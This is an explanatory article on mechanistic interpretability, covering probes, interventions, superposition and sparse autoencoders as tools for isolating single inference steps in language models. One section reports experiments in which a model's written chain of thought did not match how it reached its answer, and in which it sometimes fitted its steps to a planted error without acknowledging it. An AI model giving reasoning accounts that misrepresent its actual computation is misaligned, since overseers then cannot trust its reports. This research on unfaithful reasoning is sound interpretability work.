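# Separating the features inside language models so that single inference steps can be isolated and checked

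## What is an inference step inside a language model, and what would checking one require?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given the words "The river through the city where the Eiffel Tower stands is", a good model continues with "the Seine". The obvious way to reach that answer is to first identify the city as Paris, but "Paris" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If the model computes this intermediate result, it does so in the numbers that pass through the network. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies these internal computations, and one of its ongoing problems is isolating a single intermediate result from the many things a network computes at once. Once researchers can isolate such a result, they can inspect it, alter it and judge whether it is correct.

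### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains two modules, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

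An attention module has several heads, which move information between positions in the text. At every token position, each head computes a "query" vector and compares it with "key" vectors from the same position and all earlier ones. The head turns these comparisons into weights that add up to one, then uses them to compute a weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the "values". At the word "Tower", a head may put most of its weight on "Eiffel" and so join the two halves of the name. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. MLPs often recall facts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

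Neither module replaces the vector that it receives. Each adds its output to it. If one leaves out a rescaling operation, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ comes from the layer below and $h'_\ell$ is the sum of the first two terms. Followed back to the bottom of the stack, the equation makes the vector after any layer equal to the starting vector plus everything that the modules so far have added. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, because every layer reads from it and adds to it. The vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position is an activation. After the last layer, the model turns the activation at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and picks the next token from those scores. One such trip from bottom to top is a forward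 pass. The model then appends the new token and starts another pass.

An activation is a sum of vectors, and the individual vectors can't be read directly from the total. In a middle layer, the activation at "Tower" may encode the word itself, its position in the sentence, the fact that the phrase names a monument, and the monument's location, Paris, all in the same few thousand numbers. Models can also store more properties than the activation has dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

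### Written steps and unwritten steps

Engineers use "inference" for any run of a trained model, but an inference step is a single transition in which the model computes an intermediate value and passes it to later computation. That value is the step's content. In the Eiffel Tower question, the first step goes from the tower to its city, with Paris as the intermediate value, and the second goes from Paris to its river.

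A model can write these steps out, as in "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris. The river through Paris is the Seine." Every word it writes becomes input to the next forward pass, so the second step can start from the word "Paris". This written reasoning is called a chain of thought. If the model answers at once, it may take both steps within a single forward pass, the first in lower layers than the second. But many texts mention the Eiffel Tower and the Seine together, so the model could instead have memorized the pair and answered without using Paris as an intermediate step. A correct answer doesn't show which of these happened.

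The steps in a chain of thought are visible, but the model may not use them to compute its answer. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Schrödinger’s CoT* with GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on the addition of two three-digit numbers. They generated 256 chains in one fixed format, which adds the hundreds, tens and units of the second number in turn and then restates the sum. In each chain they changed a digit and checked whether the next number changed to match. For example, after changing "511 + 30 =" to "611 + 30 =", a model that computes from the text should write 641. Averaged over five steps, the matching number appeared 39.3% of the time. The fourth step, which follows the three additions, only requires copying the finished sum, but even there the model gave the original sum about half the time.

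In a second experiment, the model continued writing freely after the change, and the researchers labelled 60 continuations by hand. In 73.3% of them, the model openly corrected the error. In another 23.3%, it reached the correct sum without acknowledging any error, and its written steps do not lead to that answer. It either added an unnecessary step that made the false number fit or ignored its own arithmetic.

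It is less clear how much this result applies to ordinary chains. The same researchers repeated the test on one addition step while holding the attention weights at their values from runs without tampering. The model then followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when attention could adjust freely and 14.7% when they imposed weights from other tampered runs. So the tampering itself changes how the model reaches its answer. For that step, the model probably does use the written number when nothing has been altered. But it can also reach the answer another way, and a reader of the chain cannot tell which way it used.

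Cutting a chain of reasoning short avoids part of this difficulty, since nobody plants an error. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped the small model Qwen3-4B after every sentence of its reasoning and forced it to answer. After they smoothed out brief flips, the forced answer stayed the same from before the first sentence to the end in 67.0% of multiple-choice questions, but in only 23.5% of mathematics problems with numeric answers. This gap is consistent with *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026), which found across three model families that the written steps constrain what comes next more tightly when a task is harder for the model, so on easy tasks the chain may have little effect on the answer.

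A transformer computes in parallel across many components but writes text one word at a time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that written reasoning is therefore at best a selective and lossy account of that computation. The paper describes an experiment in which deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a written derivation of √144 did not change the answer, 12.

Activations can also hold information about a written step that is not apparent from its words. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on activations to distinguish the steps an answer needs from those that could be removed. The classifiers were right at least 80% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model that judged the text alone, was right at most 60% of the time. The procedure used to label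 the steps relies on the model's gradients, which may favour the classifiers somewhat.

### What a probe shows

A classifier of this kind is called a probe. To build one for the Eiffel Tower case, a researcher would run the model on many landmark names, record the activation at the last token of each name, label each activation with the landmark's city, and fit a small function that predicts the label from the activation. The simplest choice is a linear probe, a single matrix whose outputs are converted to probabilities. If the probe predicts the correct city for landmarks outside its training data, the activations contain enough information to recover the city.

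The probe may also have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary was randomly assigned one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept it at every occurrence. A probe can score well on this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They called the difference between the real score and the control score selectivity. Two probes had nearly the same accuracy on the real task but very different selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points, while a more flexible probe with one hidden layer scored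 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects that the control task gives each word one fixed label, even a word such as "love", which is a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. The best solution is then pure memorisation, which makes the control unlike any natural language task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea by shuffling the real labels among activations from the same position in a chain, so that a probe gains nothing from position alone.

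Controls of this sort guard against a probe that memorises, but they help less when the activation holds some other variable that happens to predict the label. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested probes at the point in a chain of thought just before the model names a wrong candidate, on puzzles that it went on to solve. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe for the next word was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. A probe of the same design for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% for guessing. A probe that seems to find a settled answer may therefore be finding the next word. In Qwen3-8B, however, with different questions and a different probe, the final answer was easier to read than the next word.

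A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because the information it failed to read may still be present. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tested whether a digit from a word problem is still present at the last token of the prompt. Merin made ten versions of each problem that differed only in that digit and trained a probe on the differences between their activations. This probe read the digit with an average accuracy of 0.79 to 0.88 in three models. An ordinary probe, which is given one prompt at a time, got 0.12 to 0.27, and even after 45,000 training questions its best result was 0.52.

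### Interventions, and values that nothing uses

Even a perfectly accurate probe can't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Testing that requires an intervention, in which researchers change an activation or a weight during a run and observe the effects downstream. They may delete a component's output, add a vector to the residual stream, or paste in part of an activation from another prompt (an interchange intervention). Barez and colleagues set out three quantities to measure. Necessity is the share of performance lost when researchers remove a component. For example, if accuracy falls from 90% to 30%, necessity is two thirds. Sufficiency is the share of performance that remains when they replace everything outside the component with reference values. Specificity is the size of the effect on the target behaviour, divided by the summed effects on that behaviour and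 a set of control behaviours.

Merin applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B, using a prompt with almost the same form as the Eiffel Tower question: "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The unwritten value was the country. It could be read from the activations at two tokens, but the answer depended on only one of them, which probing alone would not have shown. At the last token of the prompt, a simple readout identified the country with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00 from layer 12 onward. But when Merin replaced the whole activation there with one from a prompt about another country, the answer stayed the same at every layer tested up to the twentieth of 28. At the last token of the city's name, exchanging only the 24 dimensions that distinguish countries from one another changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs, and exchanging the whole activation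 did so in 85%.

Much simpler networks show a similar split. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but deleting the directions the probe used did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, while blocking a random link reduced it by 0.014. The deletion test may have missed an indirect role for the depth signal, since further interventions indicated that these directions help determine where attention goes.

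Interventions can also mislead. When researchers knock out one component, others can take over its work, so a component the model normally relies on looks unimportant. Kang and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Makelov and others showing that changing an activation can switch on a pathway that plays no part in ordinary runs, which makes a component look essential when the model normally does without it. The frozen-attention result on addition is a similar case, since altering a step changed how the model treated it.

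### Four requirements

Finding Paris somewhere in the network is therefore only part of checking the step that produces it. To isolate and check an inference step, a researcher has to establish four things:

1. Presence: on an ordinary run, a particular activation holds the intermediate value.
2. Use: later computation takes the value from that activation, and the output depends on it.
3. Separability: it is possible to change the value without changing anything else.
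4. Correctness: the value is right, given the inputs to the step.

Suppose the model has memorised the link from the Eiffel Tower to the Seine and never computes a city. If a researcher writes a vector for Rome into the activation at "Tower", the answer may still change to "the Tiber", because later layers handle questions about rivers in named cities and respond to a city vector when they receive one. The swap may disturb nothing else, and Paris would have been the right value, so every test except presence passes. Presence fails because the ordinary run contained no representation of Paris to replace. The experiment has therefore uncovered an ability of the later layers rather than a step in this answer.

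Now suppose the model computes Paris and keeps a copy at the last token of the prompt, where a probe finds it. The copy is correct, and a researcher can cleanly replace it with Rome, but the answer remains "the Seine" because the later layers read the city from the activation at "Tower" and don't use the copy. This example adapts Merin's result about the country to a river.

Even when Paris is present, used and right, separability can fail if the directions that carry it also influence the language of the answer. Suppose a researcher exchanges Paris for Rome and the model answers "il Tevere", the Italian name of the Tiber. The river should change, because it depends on the city, but the language should not. Since both changed, the researcher can't attribute the new output to the city alone. Merin guarded against some confusions of this kind. Exchanging the directions that encode the city's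 name had no effect, and exchanging two cities in the same country left the answer unchanged. These controls tie the effect to the country, but they don't show that everything else in the activation stayed intact, because Merin measured only the capital in each case.

A step can pass all of these tests and still be wrong. If the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rouen, that value may be present, used and cleanly exchangeable. The final answer, the Seine, will even be correct because Rouen also lies on that river, so checking only final answers would miss the error. If the model places the tower in London and answers "the Thames", the first step is wrong, but the second is right given its input. Correctness also depends on the inputs when a prompt departs from the facts. After "Suppose that the Eiffel Tower now stands in Rome", Rome is the correct value and Paris is a mistake. Probes and interventions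 cannot show whether a step is correct without an outside standard for what it should have produced. Verifiers, which are models that mark the steps of a written chain right or wrong, are meant to supply that standard for text, where the inputs to a step are on the page. For an unwritten step, a researcher must first work out which inputs the model used.

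## Why does one activation carry many things at once?

Checking a step would be much easier if each number in an activation stood for one property, because a researcher could then change the number for Paris and leave the rest alone. Some vision networks come close to this. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point to neurons (the numbers that a layer passes through its nonlinear function) that respond to curves and little else. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

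There is no reason to expect each number in the residual stream to represent a single feature. Suppose an engineer rotated the whole stream and built the opposite rotation into every weight matrix that reads from it. Leaving aside details of rescaling, the model would give exactly the same outputs, but each of the 4,096 numbers would hold something different.

### Directions instead of neurons

The properties may still come apart along other axes. Elhage and colleagues work from the linear representation hypothesis, which has two parts: an activation breaks down into features that make sense separately, and each feature has its own direction in activation space. If feature $i$ has direction $w_i$ and strength $x_i$, the activation is

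$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots + x_n w_n.$$

A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of $h$ with the feature's direction. Matrix multiplication consists of such dot products, so a neuron in the next layer can pick up a linear feature in a single step, which is one reason to expect models to represent features this way. What counts as a feature is less clear. Elhage and colleagues considered "any function of the input" and "any property a person can understand" before provisionally defining a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, a definition they admit is slightly circular.

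Superposition makes features hard to isolate. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, so when features outnumber dimensions, some of them have to overlap, and no choice of axes will separate them. Polysemantic neurons alone would not cause this difficulty. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example of two features at right angles to each other, both at 45 degrees to the two neurons. Each neuron responds to both features, but rotating the axes separates them with nothing lost.

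### Three features in two dimensions

In a small example, the features "is in Paris", "is a monument" and "the text is in French" share a plane. Their directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. When only the Paris feature is active, it reads as 1 and the other two read as −0.5. A ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, removes both false readings.

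| Active features | Paris | Monument | French | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Paris, monument | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are active, each reads as 0.5 because each lowers the other's reading by 0.5. Someone who looks only along the Paris direction can't tell this apart from a Paris feature at half strength. When all three are active, their vectors cancel, so a French text about the Eiffel Tower would produce the same activation as a text with none of the three properties. As Shi and colleagues note, no decoder can tell the two texts apart from that activation.

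The same overlap affects editing. Suppose Paris and monument are both active and a researcher deletes the Paris direction by subtracting 0.5 times $w_{\text{Paris}}$. The Paris reading falls to 0, but the monument reading rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The edit changed a second feature even though the researcher knew the Paris direction exactly, so the separability requirement fails.

Small networks learn arrangements like this in training. Elhage and colleagues trained one to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and rebuild them as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$, where the columns of $W$ are the feature directions and $b$ is a bias, a constant added to each reading. When features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of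 opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five in a pentagon. Sharing dimensions works better when features are rare because they are seldom active together, and a negative bias helps by pushing small positive false readings below zero.

The opposite pairs are also one reason a linear probe can miss a feature. If a model stores two on-or-off features in a single dimension as $h = x_1 - x_2$, a ReLU applied to $h$ recovers the first and a ReLU applied to $-h$ recovers the second, except when both are on. But Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

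### How many features fit

Directions overlap much less in a large space. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64. If 50 features are active at strength 1, the reading for an inactive feature is the sum of 50 of these small overlaps with random signs, which is typically about $\sqrt{50}/64 \approx 0.11$. Active features have readings close to 1, so a cutoff at 0.5 works well. If the noise follows a bell curve, about three inactive features in a million cross it. But with 500 active features, the noise grows to 0.35 and about one inactive feature in 13 crosses the cutoff. In a model with 100,000 features, that means more than 7,000 false readings from one activation.

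The main limit on a model is therefore how many features are active at once. The total number of features can be enormous, because the number of directions that fit with only small overlaps grows exponentially with the dimension.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves results of this kind for the same readout, $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$, whose output should be positive for exactly the active features. For $n$ features in $d$ dimensions, a suitable bias achieves this with high probability as long as the expected number of active features is at most of order $d/\log n$. The proof assumes that each feature is either on or off, that all features are on independently with the same probability, and that their directions spread almost evenly through the space with small overlaps. If the readout has to succeed for every possible combination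 of active features, the limit falls to order $\sqrt{d}$.

These are rates of growth, and at realistic sizes the constants matter. For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, with overlaps as small as geometry allows and a 1% chance of any error, the formula behind the $d/\log n$ result guarantees success for only about 20 active features on average. The worst-case formula, for an ideal arrangement in which all overlaps have the same size, gives 33. The $d/\log n$ formula guarantees more than the worst-case formula only in wider activations.

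Real models also break most of the assumptions. Their features vary in strength and tend to occur together. Most importantly, a researcher doesn't know $W$. Shi and colleagues treat finding the directions as a separate problem from reading features along known directions. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, have to estimate the directions from activations alone.

### Computing with shared neurons

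An inference step has to produce a new value from stored ones, and networks can also do this with neurons that many features share. Researchers call this computation in superposition. A network small enough to build by hand shows how it works. It takes a first name and a last name and has to decide whether both belong to the same person, out of eight famous people.

Each of the eight people gets a three-digit binary code, such as 000 for Marie Curie and 001 for Alan Turing. Each digit has two neurons, one for the four people with a 0 there and one for the four with a 1, which makes six neurons. A neuron adds 1 if the first name belongs to someone in its group, adds 1 if the last name does, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it outputs 1 only when both names come from its group. "Marie Curie" activates three neurons, one for each digit. "Marie Turing" activates only two, because 000 and 001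 agree in two digits. The output unit adds up the neurons and subtracts 2.5, so it is positive for the eight real people and negative for every false pair. Doubling the number of people takes only two more neurons, so 64 people need 12.

This network represents Marie Curie with a pattern across three neurons, each of which it also uses for other people. Deleting one of these neurons makes the network reject her name and those of the other three people in that neuron's group. A researcher needs the pattern across all three neurons to isolate her.

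The same task also has a solution without any such pattern. Each first name is assigned a different number, and the matching last name is assigned the negative of that number. Only real pairs sum to zero, so two neurons, one for positive sums and one for negative sums, are enough for any number of people. Both neurons output zero for every real person, so their outputs don't identify the person. A later step that needed that identity would have to get it from somewhere else.

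It is harder to establish whether training leads networks to compute in superposition. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over a network that Braun and colleagues (2025) trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features with only 50 neurons. It did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the training target included an extra linear task, and that the advantage disappeared without it. The penalty for errors also mattered. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the extra task and penalised errors by their fourth power instead of their square, the network did learn to share neurons among features, with each feature using five to seven neurons and each neuron serving ten to twelve features.

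The evidence for language models is more indirect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested a prediction from earlier theory. In superposition, every active feature causes small false readings on others, and a model that computes with such features has to suppress this noise while preserving the real signals. It should therefore react more to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of features.

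To get candidate directions, they wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and averaged the differences between their activations over at least 30 pairs. They then took activations from unrelated short texts at layer 2, rotated them towards a candidate direction and measured the change near the end of the model. Small rotations had little effect. For each pair of directions, they compared how far they had to rotate along either one, and along mixtures of the two, before the response passed a threshold. They modelled the response as depending on

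$$|v_1|^p + |v_2|^p,$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the parts of the change along the two directions, each scaled by the model's sensitivity to it. At $p = 2$ only the overall size counts, and a mixture does as much as a pure direction. Above 2, pure directions have the stronger effect. Superposition needs a value above 2, because a response with $p = 2$ cannot favour more directions than the activation has dimensions.

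For wealth and gender in Google's Gemma-2-9B, the fitted value of $p$ was 2.40. The median over all such concept pairs was about 2.3, compared with about 2.0 for random directions and for differences between randomly paired texts. Values above 2 also appeared in five other models. The preference is real but slight, because at $p = 2.3$ an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a pure change to have the same effect.

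Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could test only candidate feature directions, because nobody knows the true ones, and errors in the candidates would pull the exponent down towards 2. They also caution that the resistance to small changes might have nothing to do with error correction. It could be a general robustness that the model learned, or a tendency to return activations to the region where they normally lie. In preliminary experiments, they searched for directions with a high exponent and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

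If models do correct errors in this way, interventions become harder to interpret. A change that is too small, or that points slightly away from the feature, could fade before it reaches the output. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the value, when error correction had suppressed the change as noise.

### Features that need a plane

Some features need more than one direction, unlike those described so far. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week, and also the months, in order around a circle. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A feature for latitude and longitude might be reducible because it splits into two independent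 numbers, and one for dog breeds might be reducible because it splits into separate features, only one of which is active at a time. The two coordinates of a point on a circle aren't independent, because each limits the values the other can take.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They located the circle in the activation at the starting day's token, moved the point on it to a different day, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly, so a model can have the circles without being able to use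 them for the task.

Editing along one direction would fail here. If Monday is at (1, 0) on the circle, Wednesday is at about (−0.22, 0.97). Changing only Monday's first coordinate to match Wednesday's gives (−0.22, 0), a point near the centre that doesn't represent any day. A researcher has to change both coordinates in the plane. This is still manageable, since a plane, like a line, can be nearly at right angles to other features. But the experiment doesn't show that the plane can change while everything else stays the same, because the researchers had averaged out everything else. They also found few other features of this kind that they could interpret, and couldn't say whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

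### Overlap that follows meaning

The estimate of 0.11 for the noise from 50 active features assumes that features overlap by chance, but some overlaps may reflect how the features are related. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference, which comes from a lack of space, from structural interference, where features share dimensions because they have something in common in the data.

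Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied the structural kind in a network whose features they knew. They trained it to compress and rebuild lists showing which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so their directions overlapped, and the presence of "December" helped the network rebuild "Christmas". When all twelve months appeared, their contributions nearly cancelled and did not produce a false "Christmas". The network relied even more on other words to rebuild "Beatles". It rebuilt "Beatles" poorly when the word stood alone, but the surrounding words improved the result in 81% of the passages that contained it.

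The months in this network also formed a circle, although the network had no calendar arithmetic to do. They did so because January occurs more often with December and February than with August. In other small networks, whose data had no such correlations, Prieto and colleagues found circles that were used in a calculation. So the shape alone doesn't show what a model uses it for.

When overlap between features helps the network, a clean edit is harder to define. If a researcher removes "December" and the reading for "Christmas" drops, the edit may have isolated "December" poorly, or the drop may reflect how the network normally represents Christmas. A method that forces the two directions apart would remove both the side effect and the relation between the two features.

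Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, argues that overlap also encodes how concepts combine, as when "surprise" means something different next to "birthday" than next to "diagnosis". A step that depends on such a combination might have no direction of its own to isolate. To test this, Claflin trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B and added a component that predicts the autoencoder's remaining error from combinations of features. The error fell by 23.4%, but the linear part of the component supplied 95.5% of that correction, and the nonlinear part, on which the argument mainly rests, supplied 4.5%. Claflin also grants that a much larger autoencoder might learn some of these combinations by itself. Altering one unit in the added component did change the model's preference for formal and emotional words in a way that the two qualities could not explain separately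 ($p = 0.027$). However, Claflin had picked that unit from 7,500 because it responded most strongly to the same two qualities, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

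## How do sparse autoencoders separate mixed features, and where do they separate them wrongly?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished language model to find the model's feature directions. It rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a long list of directions. The list is called the SAE's dictionary, and each entry is a dictionary unit. Training requires no labels, such as which texts mention Paris, and relies instead on features being rare. If only a few dozen of the model's many features are active at any token, rebuilding each activation from a few units has a fair chance of finding the real feature directions. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 2,304 numbers per activation, researchers often train dictionaries of 65,536 units.

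### One activation, there and back

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a code $z$ with one number per unit, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation $\hat h$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d.$$

Each row of $W_e$ determines when a unit is active, and each column of $W_d$ is the direction that the unit writes. Training adjusts both matrices and the biases to minimise

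$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active unit, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The columns of $W_d$ must keep length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the columns to compensate.

Suppose activations have two numbers and an SAE has learned three units: Paris with direction (1, 0), monument with (0, 1) and French with (0.28, −0.96). Its encoder uses the same three directions, and all biases are zero. A text about a monument in Paris has the activation (2, 1). The readings are 2 for Paris, 1 for monument and 0.28 × 2 − 0.96 × 1 = −0.4 for French. The ReLU sets the last to zero, so the code is (2, 1, 0), and the decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, 1). The error is zero, and with $\lambda = 0.1$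 the penalty is 0.3.

A second text mentions Paris but no monument, and its activation is (2, 0). The French unit reads 0.56, although the text isn't in French, and the decoder returns about (2.16, −0.54). A bias of −0.6 on the French unit would set this false reading to zero, but it would also reduce a genuine reading of 2 to 1.4.

Later designs avoid this by changing the rule for which readings are kept. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each unit and keeps any reading above it at full size, so a threshold of 0.6 removes the 0.56 and leaves a reading of 2 unchanged. TopK drops the penalty and keeps the $K$ largest readings of each activation. In the example, no single $K$ works for both texts, because $K = 1$ removes the monument from the first and $K = 2$ keeps the false French reading in the second. BatchTopK instead keeps the largest readings across a whole batch. If it keeps three across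 the two texts, it keeps 2 and 1 from the first and 2 from the second, which is right for both. After training, BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold, so that the code for one text doesn't depend on the others in its batch.

Researchers measure an SAE's sparsity by its L0, the average number of active units per token. At an L0 of 40, a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B reproduces about 72% of the variance in the activations. The rest is reconstruction error, which could contain an intermediate value that no unit shows.

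The loss depends on how accurate the code is and how little activity it uses, not on what the units mean, so the SAE can learn a code that is sparser than the features themselves. Suppose it adds a fourth unit that points along (2, 1). This unit alone reproduces the first activation at a strength of 2.24, which reduces the penalty from 0.3 to 0.22. The loss improves, but the Paris unit no longer activates on a text about Paris.

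### Splitting

In a small dictionary, one unit may respond to every punctuation mark. A larger dictionary can replace it with separate units for commas, periods and question marks. A comma then needs only one active unit instead of two, one for "punctuation" and one for "comma". Each new unit writes the shared punctuation direction as well as its own. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that the language model may be using the general property, which no longer has a unit. They also cite Leask and others, who doubled the size of a dictionary and found that only a third of the larger dictionary's units represented anything new.

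Splitting causes limited harm if a researcher can find all the units involved. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for units that detect the first letter of a word and found two for L, one for the lowercase letter and one for the capital. They detected such splits by fitting a probe to the best single unit, then to the best two, and so on, and measuring the F1 score each time. (F1 combines precision, the share of a detector's positive results that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that it catches. A perfect detector scores 1.) For L, the second unit raised F1 by about 0.08 and each further unit added less than 0.01, so a researcher can check whether a word starts with L by reading both units.

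### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice because the general unit survives and looks intact. It can arise whenever one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". Let $f_1$ be the direction of the general feature and $f_2$ that of the specific one, both of length 1 and at right angles. The model's activation is then either $f_1$ alone or $f_1 + f_2$. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs in which a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the general direction the specific unit takes over:

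| | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| General unit | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Specific unit | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

On $f_1$ alone, the code is (1, 0) and the reconstruction is exact. On $f_1 + f_2$, the general unit reads $1 - \delta$ and the specific unit reads 1, so the decoder returns

$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2.$$

This is exact too, whatever the value of $\delta$. But the two readings add up to $2 - \delta$, so the average sparsity cost is

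$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10},$$

where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features occur and $p_{10}$ the probability that the general one occurs alone. The cost keeps falling until $\delta = 1$, at which point the general unit is silent every time the specific feature is present. If the general feature occurs in 25% of activations and the specific one in 5%, absorption lowers the cost from 0.30 to 0.25 without any loss of accuracy.

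The calculation allows the specific unit's column to grow longer than 1. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for columns of fixed length. The specific unit then needs an activation of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, which is still less than the total of 2 for separate units. TopK doesn't remove the incentive to use one unit either, since an SAE that represents "short" with one unit can activate another to reduce its error elsewhere.

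Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second feature could occur only with the first, the first feature's unit stopped responding to inputs containing both. Even when 5% of the second feature's occurrences came without the first, that unit's response to inputs containing both fell from 1.00 to 0.67.

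The test on a real model used SAEs that Google DeepMind had published for Gemma-2-2B. The prompts gave a few words with their first letters and then asked for the first letter of another word. In one SAE at layer 3, unit 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not activate on "short", although a probe detects the S there and the model can spell the word. Another unit, 1085, activates on variants of "short". Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of unit 6510's. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" feature.

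They then deleted each unit in turn and measured how far the model's score for S fell relative to the average score for the other letters. Deleting unit 1085, the "short" unit, lowered the relative score by more than 6, and no other unit had an effect close to 1. After they removed the probe's direction from unit 1085, deleting the unit no longer had a significant effect. The information that "short" starts with S was therefore passing through this unit.

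To count such cases, they took words on which the probe was right and all the first-letter units were inactive. A word counted as absorbed if deleting one unit had the largest effect, by a margin of at least 1, and that unit's direction had a similarity above 0.025 with the probe's. By this measure, every SAE they tested showed absorption, and larger and sparser dictionaries had more of it. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where the general unit is only weakened or where several units share the absorbed direction. The method also stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, and deleting it at the word's position has little effect.

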